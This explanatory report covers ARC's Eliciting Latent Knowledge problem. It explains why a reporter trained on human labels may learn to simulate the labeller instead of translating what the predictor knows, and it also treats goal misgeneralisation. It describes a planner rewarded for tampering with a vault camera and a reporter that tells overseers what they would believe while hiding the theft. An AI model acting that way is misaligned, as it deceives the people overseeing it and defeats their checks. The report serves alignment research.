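# Why a reporter trained on human labels can do best by simulating the human

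## The predictor, the reporter and the two ways to answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The obvious approach is to ask the model questions and train it to give the answers that careful people give. The report explains that this might not work because a model can match those answers either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what people would believe.

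### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many other sensors and moving parts. These are too intricate for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to forecast their ratings, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage rates well. Some of the actions it finds will stop a robber, but others will replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage will look just as good. The search doesn't distinguish between these plans because it uses only the ratings of footage.

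It may even favour the wrong kind. *My research methodology*, an earlier essay by Christiano, describes much the same design and points out that staged footage can look better than any real future the system could bring about. Christiano thought it fairly likely, though far from certain, that a strong enough search would eventually exploit this. He thought this might be a long way off.

The owner could install more cameras that monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. It may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner competing with a system that keeps searching for ways around the sensors. They would rather extract the information the predictor already has.

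The evidence that the predictor knows anything about the tampering is its accuracy. Once the camera is fed a false picture, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. If the predictor works through the actions that led to this and still predicts the footage correctly, its internal computation must contain some information about the switch. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on informal signs. The most useful one here is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the tampering and thereby improves the model's predictions.

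The predictor can know more than the human even when both receive the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model and a human operator both receive a drone's laser range readings. The operator can't interpret the raw points, but the model can use them to infer the size and shape of nearby objects. The paper uses a model's "beliefs" to mean its internal causal picture of the world, without assuming anything about whether the model has a mind. This report uses "know" in the same limited sense.

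### Attaching a reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that first infers what is going on and then generates footage from the result. They propose adding a second output module, the reporter, which shares the first stage and answers questions in ordinary language. A rater who sees a reassuring video could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", the rater can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

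Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers. ARC's starting proposal is to collect them from easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that people can easily see. Labellers, whose answers serve as the training targets, look at the footage and the actions and answer questions about them. Training then adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, the average penalty for departing from the labellers' answers. ARC hopes that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones, where no labeller could tell what had happened. It finds this plausible at first sight because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

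### Two models of the same room

To see what else training might produce, ARC models the reasoning of both the predictor and the labellers as Bayes nets.

A Bayes net is a graph in which each node stands for a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage is on a certain wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node carries probabilities for its own values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

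P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and working out how probable the various values of the others have become.

A net with three nodes can show how a reasonable person goes wrong. The nodes are whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the camera is working, and whether the picture shows a diamond. Suppose a person puts the chance of theft at 1 in 100 and the chance of a rigged camera at 1 in 1,000, and treats the two as independent. A working camera shows what is there, and a rigged one always shows a diamond. If the picture shows a diamond, either the diamond is there, which had a probability of 0.99, or it is gone and the camera is rigged, which had a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The person should now put the chance of theft at about 1 in 100,000. They will therefore answer that the diamond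 is safe, and in the rare case where it has been stolen, they will be wrong without having made an error of reasoning.

In ARC's test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the footage and for the actions, infers probabilities for everything else in its own net, and outputs the probabilities for the rest of the footage. If the camera will show a diamond only because someone is going to rig it, the rigging has to appear somewhere in those probabilities. The labeller has a different net. In training, the labeller sees both parts of the footage and the actions, infers the remaining nodes, and answers each question from the relevant nodes.

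Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that some of a messy predictor's reasoning could well resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a sound training method to fail just because the predictor was simple. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for entries that followed the report, adds that Bayes nets are one of several test cases. In another, the model deduces conclusions from premises that a neural network generates.

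### Direct translator and human simulator

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator. It reads the values the predictor has inferred for its own nodes, converts them into values for nodes in the human net, and answers from the relevant human nodes, as a labeller would.

ARC illustrates the conversion with the diamond's location. The predictor might have one node for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human net has a single node, "where the diamond is", with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human node's values covers those coordinates, and sets the node to that value. This conversion is easy to state, but ARC has no general recipe for such conversions.

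The reporter ARC fears is the human simulator. It takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the footage, the actions and the predicted second part. It then runs a copy of the labeller's inference on these, fills in the human nodes with whatever a person would conclude, and answers from the relevant nodes. The predictor's inferences about the diamond's position affect the answer only through the predicted footage.

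Written side by side, with *s* for the predictor's inferred state, *v₁* and *v₂* for the two parts of the footage and *a* for the actions:

- direct translator: answer = read( translate( *s* ) )
- human simulator: answer = read( infer( *v₁*, *a*, *v₂* ) )

Both reporters end with the same step, *read*, and differ only in how they set the values of the human nodes. The direct translator sets them to what a person ought to believe given the predictor's knowledge, and the human simulator sets them to what a person would believe after watching the video.

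The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in easy cases. Suppose a robber enters a vault run by a weak AI and walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera. In the predictor's net, the diamond's coordinates are now inside the robber's pack, so the direct translator sets the location node to "inside a robber's pack" and answers that the diamond is not in the room. The human simulator runs the labeller's inference on the footage and gets the same value and answer. They also agree when someone tampers with the camera so clumsily that any viewer would notice.

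Suppose the strong planner now chooses actions that are too complicated for a person to follow, and that leave the camera showing an untouched pedestal while a robber carries the diamond away. The coordinates are again inside the pack, so the direct translator again answers "no". The human simulator starts from a picture of a diamond and a list of actions that mean nothing to a person. With the three-node net above, it would put the chance of theft at 1 in 100,000, so it answers "yes". A rater who relies on that answer will approve the plan, and the planner is again rewarded for any tampering that fools people.

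*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stricter oversight than they had in training, still uses both terms unchanged. Friedl and colleagues broaden the second to "evaluation simulator", because a model could learn to imitate an automatic grader just as it could a human one.

ARC also distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. The direct translator is honest, but it is truthful only where the predictor is right. If a robber's trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, and ARC does not consider this a failure.

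### Which wrong answers count

ARC therefore needs a test for the wrong answers that do count, and Christiano and colleagues give it three parts.

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that a person can easily grasp, and the situation should be a central example of its kind. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there.
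- The model knows better. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its answer denies that the event took place.

A convincing fake on the pedestal meets all the conditions. The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it has inferred that a fake will be there. It can predict how people use "diamond" and "still in the room", and the real diamond is plainly gone.

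ARC deliberately does not ask the reporter to settle borderline cases or to explain ideas that people lack. If an AI assembled a strawberry from scratch, for example, the reporter would not have to say whether it was "really" a strawberry. This restriction makes the problem easier to solve, so a proposal that still fails is harder to excuse.

ARC looks for such failures on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which that method could produce a bad reporter. Unless the builder can show that the situation is implausible, the builder must propose another method.

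One plausible situation in which a method fails is enough to reject it, which is what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) means by working in the worst case. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the same game, allows any counterexample, however improbable. The counterexample does have to be coherent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano withdraws the first version of one of his own failure stories, in which an AI simulates the physical world in fine detail, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. ARC chose this strict standard because it fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little time to find a replacement. A successful counterexample doesn't show how often the failure would occur, and ARC itself wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

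The breaker's counterexample to the plan of training on easy cases is the human simulator. Because the training targets are people's answers, the loss gives the truthful reporter no advantage over it.

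## Why copying the labeller scores better when labels contain predictable errors

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers as long as the labellers understand every training case. Suppose that in one training clip, someone steals the diamond and rigs the camera. The labeller doesn't notice and marks the diamond as safe. The human simulator also answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator reports the theft, and the loss counts this as a mistake. Christiano and colleagues point out that, since people produced the labels, the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", and they add that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will favour the simulator. This is nearly right, but the result also depends on which mistakes the labellers make and how many.

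### The loss of each reporter

Let *o* be everything the labeller sees, which is the actions and both parts of the footage. Let *z* be everything the reporter can read from the predictor, which includes the predictor's inferred state and enough information for the reporter to recover *o*. Let *H(o)* be the labeller's answer and *T(z)* the direct translator's answer, which is the one that best fits the predictor's model of events.

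The simplest loss is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an answer that differs from the label and 0 for an answer that matches it. The average losses are then:

- human simulator: Pr[ *H(o)* ≠ *H(o)* ] = 0
- direct translator: Pr[ *T(z)* ≠ *H(o)* ]

No reporter can do better than zero, and the translator reaches zero only if it never disagrees with the labeller in training. Neither formula includes what actually happened in the vault, so a disagreement counts against the translator whether the labeller or the predictor is wrong. If both are wrong in the same way, the translator is not penalised.

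Reporters usually output probabilities, and the standard penalty is log loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the actual label, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.01 nats if the reporter gave that label 99%, and about 4.6 nats if it gave 1%.

Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so let *p(y | o)* be the probability that a labeller who sees *o* gives the label *y*. The argument assumes that the label depends on *z* only through *o*, so that, given *o*, nothing else in the predictor's state helps the reporter predict the label. This is reasonable if the labeller has no other information. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to Christiano's earlier posts on the problem, makes this assumption by defining an idealised human answer that depends only on the question and the observations.

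For a reporter that gives each label the probability *q(y | z)*, the average log loss splits into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the labels given *o* + average KL divergence between *p* and *q*

The entropy is the average loss that would remain for someone who knew exactly how labellers behave and saw what they see. It measures how unpredictable the labels are, and no reporter can reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra average loss from using the probabilities *q* when the labels follow *p*:

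KL = Σ *p(y | o)* ln( *p(y | o)* / *q(y | z)* )

The divergence is never negative. Since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, the sum Σ *p* ln( *q* / *p* ), which is minus the divergence, is at most Σ *q* − Σ *p*. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that difference is zero. The divergence is zero only when *q* and *p* are the same.

The human simulator sets *q* equal to *p*, so it reaches the minimum loss. Any reporter with different probabilities has a higher loss, including the direct translator wherever it disagrees with the labellers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two possible worlds with identical footage, only one of which contains the diamond. A labeller will produce the same labels in both, so a reporter that does not distinguish between them gets the lowest loss. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for agents that remain optimal however their environment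 shifts.

The formula constrains a reporter's answers but not how the reporter computes them. If the labellers had a single quirk, such as always misreading one dial, a reporter could translate honestly and then adjust its answers to reproduce that error. It would match the simulator's loss in training and answer honestly about everything else. This becomes less efficient as the errors become more varied, because each quirk needs its own adjustment, while one model of the labeller reproduces them all.

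### Random slips and predictable errors

Some labelling errors don't help the simulator at all. Suppose a labeller's finger slips on 1% of labels, and nothing in *o* or *z* indicates when. Under 0-1 loss, both reporters get those labels wrong. Under log loss, both do best by giving the intended answer 99% probability, which leaves an average loss of 0.056 nats, the entropy of the labels. The translator has to allow for slips, because a reporter that always gave its answer 100% probability would have an infinite loss at the first one.

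A predictable error is one that follows from what the labeller saw. For example, the person in the three-node net will answer that the diamond is safe whenever a rigged camera shows one, however carefully they look, so anyone who knows how they reason can foresee the wrong answer. An earlier post by Christiano, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, lists predictable errors as a reason why training might produce a policy that games the loss function. Such a policy can have a lower loss than one that answers honestly because it anticipates the labeller's errors and reproduces them.

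Many errors are only partly predictable. Suppose labellers get a certain kind of question wrong one time in ten, and nobody can predict which time. The true answer is still the best single guess at the label, so the simulator gains nothing under 0-1 loss. Under log loss, it gains about 0.14 nats per question on average over a translator that is always 99% confident, because it assigns the wrong answer a probability of 10% rather than 1%. That is much less than it gains from an error it can predict with certainty. Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels from different people, who might make different mistakes. If the reporter can't tell who labelled a clip, this also makes each person's mistakes harder to predict.

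Whether an error is random also depends on how much the model knows. In the essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (last edited in 2016), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a person who presses a button whenever there is a strawberry in front of an AI's webcam. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the webcam is showing a scarf. The error looks random to anyone thinking about strawberries, but a model that also represents the control room can learn that a button press is more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor.

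The banana peel affected the label even though the labeller didn't see it, which breaks the assumption that labels depend on *z* only through *o*. The formula still holds if *p(y | z)* replaces *p(y | o)*. The reporter with the lowest loss then predicts the label from everything in the predictor's state. It simulates the whole process that produces labels, including parts unrelated to anyone's beliefs. A more capable predictor can predict more of the errors, so slips that were random to a weaker predictor can become predictable without any change in the labels.

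### How many labels it takes

A few predictable errors may not decide which reporter training produces, because the result depends on the learning process's inductive bias as well as the loss. This bias makes some reporters easier to reach than others before any labels come in. Suppose it favours the direct translator. An example with invented numbers shows how long that preference would last.

Say that 1% of the labels are predictable errors on yes-or-no questions, and that each reporter always gives its own answer 99%. On the other labels the two reporters agree and have the same loss. On an error, the simulator gives the label 99% and the translator gives it 1%, so the translator's loss is higher by

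ln(0.99 / 0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats

Averaged over all the labels, this is about 0.046 nats each. Suppose the built-in preference for the translator is 1,000 nats, so training would choose the translator unless its total loss was more than 1,000 nats higher. This preference is equivalent to odds of e¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The errors still outweigh it after 1,000 / 0.046, or about 21,800 labels, of which only about 218 are wrong.

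Cleaner labels postpone this point in proportion to the error rate:

| Rate of predictable errors | Labels needed to outweigh 1,000 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 21,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 218,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 218 billion |

The number of errors is about 218 in every row. The preference can absorb that many, however many correct labels surround them.

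Christiano's post *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* (also published as *A problem and three ideas*) suggests how large such preferences might be, using figures that are also illustrative. On top of a shared model of the world, the part that predicts human answers takes 1,000 bits to specify and the part that answers honestly takes 10,000. A learning process that favours short descriptions would therefore prefer the simulator by 9,000 bits before seeing any errors. If a new method instead gave the translator a 9,000-bit advantage (about 6,240 nats), a 1% error rate would cancel it after roughly 136,000 labels.

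This way of counting treats training as weighing a prior probability against the evidence. A commenter on the post objected that stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by making many small adjustments to its weights, does not do this. Christiano models it as a regression with a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values, and such a penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior. Real training only roughly resembles this model, so the figure of 21,800 is not a forecast.

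The example counts the preference once, however many labels there are. Many training set-ups instead add a penalty of fixed strength to the average loss, whose influence does not shrink as labels are added. The translator could then keep the better score however many labels there were, if its advantage in the penalty exceeded 0.046 nats per label. The penalty would still have to favour the translator, and one that strong might also keep the reporter from learning an accurate translation.

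### Why "training bug" is the wrong diagnosis

With a fixed preference, collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse. *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* argues that if people keep adding training data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever to fix or ignore them, training will converge on the model that predicts human answers "no matter how good our inductive bias is". Training for longer on the same labels can have a similar effect. A reporter might first learn the broad pattern that honest reporting and copying the labeller have in common, then learn the labellers' particular mistakes later, when doing so is the only way left to reduce the loss.

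Training reaches a lower loss with the simulator than it would with the direct translator, so the problem is not a bug such as a badly chosen step size, which would keep the loss high. The usual check, testing the model on labelled examples held out from training, wouldn't reveal the problem. The same people labelled those examples and made the same kinds of mistakes, so the simulator would score better on them too.

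Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the point with a language model that answers a question about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck". The model was trained to predict how texts continue, and texts about broken mirrors often continue like that, so it was a mistake to expect the truth from it. If someone then trains the model on a long list of answers marked right or wrong, and one mark is incorrect, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" still does. A single wrong mark is enough to favour the second rule only if the model has to fit every example exactly. In the numerical illustration, it took about 218 wrong marks.

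### Removing the errors

The natural response is to clean the labels. An appendix to the ARC report discusses this and begins by noting that any systematic error gives the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, so in some sense the labels must contain no systematic errors.

The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the labels do not have to be true. *A problem and three ideas* gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. A more careful look at the video later doesn't reveal the chair either, so the wrong count stays in the training set. If the model has no knowledge of the chair, the direct translator gives the same wrong count and loses nothing. Christiano therefore aims for labels with no errors that the model can identify. In the notation used above, the errors that matter are the cases where *H(o)* differs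 from *T(z)*, so a predictor with more knowledge requires better labels.

Christiano and colleagues suggest four ways of getting there.

A loss that rewards exact imitation penalises honest answers even when the labeller is right about everything, because it also rewards predicting the labeller's choice of words, as a commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out. Penalising only clearly worse answers would avoid this. The effect could be large. Suppose there are four equally good ways to word each answer, the simulator predicts the labeller's wording with certainty, and the translator gives each wording a probability of 25%. The translator's loss is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, on every answer. That is thirty times the average loss from the errors in the earlier illustration, and it would cancel a 1,000-nat preference for the translator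 after about 720 answers.

ARC's alternative is to generate a second answer to the same question and show both to a person. The first answer has a loss of 1 if the person finds it unambiguously worse than the second, and 0 otherwise. Differences in wording and close calls therefore add no loss. This is harder to apply when answers are probabilities. If the diamond stays where it is, a reporter that gave this a 10% probability was not clearly wrong, whereas one that said "no" was. ARC's solution is to draw one concrete state of affairs at a time from the predictor, ask the reporter about it, and estimate probabilities from many draws.

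This removes a large source of disagreement, but it does not help when the labeller is confident and mistaken. Someone who sees an untouched pedestal on a rigged camera will judge "the diamond is gone" to be unambiguously worse than "the diamond is safe". Christiano described an earlier version of the same idea in his reply to the comment about wording. He thought it still had many problems and that it wasn't obvious whether they could be solved.

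The second proposal targets confident mistakes by training another AI model to point out ways the labeller might be wrong. The labeller may then often be unsure and give no judgement, which ARC considers acceptable if the labeller is still confident and right in enough cases. ARC expects the critic's task to be fairly easy for a model that can predict events, predict what people will conclude about them, and tell when the two differ.

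But the critic must be trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything. They hope to prevent this with techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, or iterated amplification, in which people use trusted AI assistants to help train the next ones. The proposal also shifts the training set toward easy cases, where the two reporters agree anyway, because those tend to be the clips in which a labeller stays confident after hearing every objection.

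Using fewer labels leaves less room for mistakes. ARC says that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the process can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. If errors are independent, a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one error in the set. At 1 in a million, the chance falls to 1%.

ARC does not think this will be enough by itself. Some ways of learning from fewer examples might favour the simulator. For instance, a reporter that shares weights with the predictor may learn to simulate the human faster by reusing what the predictor has already learned about people. Also, in the hardest cases the honest reporter is complicated relative to the predictor, so it is likely to need many examples.

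A project that wanted a billion labels without a single error would need an error rate of around 10⁻⁹. ARC thinks that people could achieve this with realistic levels of care and paranoia, but that doing so for every label might cost too much. It suggests re-examining influential outliers, so that the effort goes to the few labels that matter most.

To find these errors, the trainers would set aside some situations in which the two reporters give different answers. They would then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given answer, to see which examples push the reporter towards the simulator's answers. If only a handful of examples have this effect, they should stand out, and people can relabel them more carefully or remove them. This method seems well suited to rare, scattered errors. It is less clear that it would work for a misconception that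 all the labellers share, since that could affect much of the dataset, and then no example would look unusual.

The appendix gives no experimental results for any of the four proposals, and ARC presents them as plausible approaches. ARC argues for setting label errors aside partly because there are several such proposals, and partly because of the order of work. A method that reliably produces the direct translator from perfect labels will still do so with some small number of imperfect ones. ARC calls this number the method's margin of error, and in the numerical illustration it was about 218 labels. Nobody can say how clean the labels need to be until they have such a method and can estimate its margin. ARC expects the method will have to change anyway, since ordinary training might produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, and people may not yet know what kind of data the new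 method would need.

### Yudkowsky's strawberry

Yudkowsky starts with an example of labelling in which one person, User1, places objects on a pedestal, and another, User2, looks at them and presses a button if she sees a strawberry. They want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry on the pedestal". But the strawberry on the pedestal is only one link in a causal chain. The strawberry grows on a farm, User1 puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it and classifies it, and her hand presses the button. The AI might learn a concept that matches any of these links from the same examples.

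Concepts that refer to later links in the chain fit the labels better. "Whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry" covers both real strawberries and a good plastic one. "Whatever presses the button" covers these and the banana peel. The concept of an actual strawberry can't account for errors further along the chain. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, the best possible classifier of the button labels "will always pass through User2" and anything else that might press the button.

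Besides counting labelling errors, he considers an AI that can choose its own examples. If it tests whether a plastic strawberry counts by showing one to User2, she presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept. Asking for more feedback then creates new predictable errors, which ARC's fixed set of easy cases avoids. He also argues that an AI might understand strawberries long before it understands User2's psychology. Until it does, "strawberry" is the best concept available to it, and the training appears to work.

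Yudkowsky also considers forbidding the AI from using its model of User2 when it classifies objects. The AI might still represent the same information as a very complicated property of the object that happens to match what would fool her. Even so, he doesn't think the problem is impossible. A learning algorithm might keep everything about User2 in one part of its causal model, or stop the concept of a strawberry from growing more complex once the AI has learned it well enough.

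ARC regards this as essentially the same counterexample as its human simulator, and says the disagreement is about which part to work on first. It also notes that Yudkowsky might use "best possible" classifier to mean something other than the best fit to the training labels, such as the simplest or most natural way to predict them. That would bring his concern close to ARC's interest in inductive bias.

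The two views are easier to reconcile if they are read as claims about different amounts of labelling. Yudkowsky's claim is about the limit, where a model finds every regularity in the labelling process. In that limit, any predictable error eventually outweighs a fixed preference for the direct translator, and Christiano's earlier post agrees. ARC's optimism is about a finite set of labels whose errors stay within some margin, and it seems reasonable there. That margin exists only if something in the training already favours the direct translator, because even with every predictable error removed, the translator and the human simulator can have exactly the same loss.

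## Why the two reporters tie when labels contain no errors

Suppose the labellers answer questions only about clips they fully understand, and every answer is true. Suppose the predictor is also right about these clips, so that the direct translator's answers are true. The human simulator gives the answers the labellers would give, which are also true. The two reporters then agree on the whole training set and have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". They consider this enough reason to reject the plan of training on easy cases, unless someone can show why it won't fail.

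### More labels do not change the odds

In the earlier notation, *H(o)* = *T(z)* for every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers. They tie whichever loss the trainers choose, because log loss, 0-1 loss and a human comparison of two answers all score a reporter by its answers.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for a learner that weighs reporters by how well they predict the labels. Let *q_T(yᵢ)* and *q_S(yᵢ)* be the probabilities that the translator and the simulator give to the actual label in case *i*. Then:

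odds after *n* labels = prior odds × [ *q_T(y₁)* / *q_S(y₁)* ] × … × [ *q_T(yₙ)* / *q_S(yₙ)* ]

The product of the fractions is the likelihood ratio. If both reporters give every true label 99%, each fraction is 1, so the product is also 1. A predictable error would multiply it by 1/99.

Suppose the learner initially assigns a probability of 1% to the translator, 4% to the simulator, and 95% to various reporters that get easy cases wrong. A large, clean training set rules out the inaccurate reporters, which leaves the translator with 20% and the simulator with 80%. The odds between the two are still 1 to 4, and no number of additional clean labels would change them. Training nevertheless appears to be working, because the loss has fallen steadily and the translator is twenty times as probable as it was at the start.

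Clean labels would also preserve a prior preference for the translator, such as the 1,000 nats in the earlier illustration, but they cannot create one. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports his impression that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to generalise to honest answers. In Bayesian terms, they expect the prior to favour the translator.

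The tie is exact only if the answers match in every respect that affects the loss. Under log loss, two reporters that both answer "yes" will score differently if one is more confident. A difference in wording would also break the tie, as in the earlier example of four equally good phrasings.

Further training doesn't break the tie either. Take a reporter with weights *w* that outputs a number *f(xᵢ)* for each input *xᵢ*, and penalise the squared distance from the label. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to

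Σ 2( *f(xᵢ)* − *yᵢ* ) ∇*f(xᵢ)*

where ∇*f(xᵢ)* is the effect of each weight on the output. Once the reporter fits every label, each bracket is zero and the weights stop moving. This is true of a translator and equally true of a simulator. Log loss never quite reaches zero, so its gradient only shrinks, but what remains pushes for more confidence in answers that both reporters already give.

A standard guarantee of good generalisation would not rule out the simulator either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that statistical learning theory measures success by "true risk", the probability of misclassifying a new case from the same distribution as the training data. Both reporters have zero true risk on easy cases, so the simulator would meet any such guarantee despite failing on cases from a different distribution.

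### Four scenes from the vault

Three kinds of scene can appear in training, because people can judge them. The fourth kind appears only after deployment, when a strong planner runs the vault. For each scene, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Scene | When it occurs | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | training | yes | yes | yes |
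| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | training | no | no | no |
| A robber pockets the diamond, then visibly tapes a photograph of it over the lens | training | no | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond while the camera receives a false picture that no person could detect | deployment | no | no | yes |

Each kind of training scene removes some bad reporters. If the diamond were safe in every clip, a reporter that always said "yes" would fit the labels. Open robberies rule it out, but they leave a reporter that checks whether the picture shows a diamond. Scenes with a taped photograph rule out that reporter too. The human simulator fits the labels in all three kinds of scene, because a person watching these clips would reach the right answer. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the simplest scene, arguing that a million cases in which the diamond is safe and people approve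 cannot distinguish "the diamond is safe" from "humans think the diamond is safe".

A correct label on the last scene would separate the two reporters. If each assigns 99% probability to its own answer, one "no" label would multiply the odds in the translator's favour by 99, and two such labels would multiply them by 9,801. But a person who can't detect the tampering would write "yes", which would multiply the odds in the simulator's favour by 99. Leaving the scene out avoids that false label but also removes the evidence that could separate the reporters. The labels contain no errors because the trainers kept only the scenes that people can judge, and the reporters agree on those scenes.

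### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

The same kind of tie occurs outside question answering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent in a video game that receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, because in training that almost always led to the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The feedback is correct and the agent stays competent in new situations, but it pursues something its designers did not intend.

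*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a general model of how this can happen, in which two settings of a network's weights perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. The network's inductive biases and chance, including the random starting weights, determine which setting training finds.

In one of their examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know in advance. During training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. "Follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" lead to the same path. The researchers later replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe the penalties. It still navigated the obstacles well, so it hadn't lost its ability to move around.

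Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as when the agent got stuck near the edge of the map after they turned its view upside down. The human simulator's failure resembles the sphere agent's original failure. In the last scene of the table, it still predicts human beliefs accurately, but it wrongly reports those beliefs as its answers.

In another of their experiments, agents collected apples and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting too many shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. The tie here was only approximate, and more varied training broke it. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because they had met situations without monsters.

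Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare the informative situations have to be. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible score, it may stop with this mouse when α is no larger than ε.

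Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the mazes with the highest regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable score. The adversary will move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with near-minimal worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise within the space of mazes. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

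The remedy requires training in the informative mazes and a reliable reward there. Both are reasonable assumptions in a simulator whose designer knows where the cheese is. In the SmartVault, the informative scene is one with undetectable tampering, and only someone who already knew that the diamond was gone could provide a reliable reward.

### Causal influence diagrams and honest answers

Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens turn the argument about reporters into theorems in their June 2026 preprint on the impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for an agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from what the agent observes before choosing. A utility node gives the score. A policy specifies the probabilities at the decision node, which are not part of the diagram. A policy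 is optimal if it has the highest expected score.

Their main example is an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the agent's answer, and *E* a human engineer's verdict. The score *U* is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. The engineer can judge the code in the training set correctly, so *E* = *Y* there. Later the agent receives adversarial code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

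Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the environment works and another for the agent's model of it. They assume that both contain the same variables, which sets aside the possibility of mismatched concepts, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. They keep ARC's distinction between truthful and honest answers. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*, and honest if, by the probabilities Pr_A in the agent's own model:

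Pr_A( *Y* = *y* | observations ) ≥ Pr_A( *Y* = *ŷ* | observations ) for every value *ŷ*

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but believes that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. This call is also honest, but it is wrong because the referee's model of the linesmen is wrong, whereas the first referee only lacked information.

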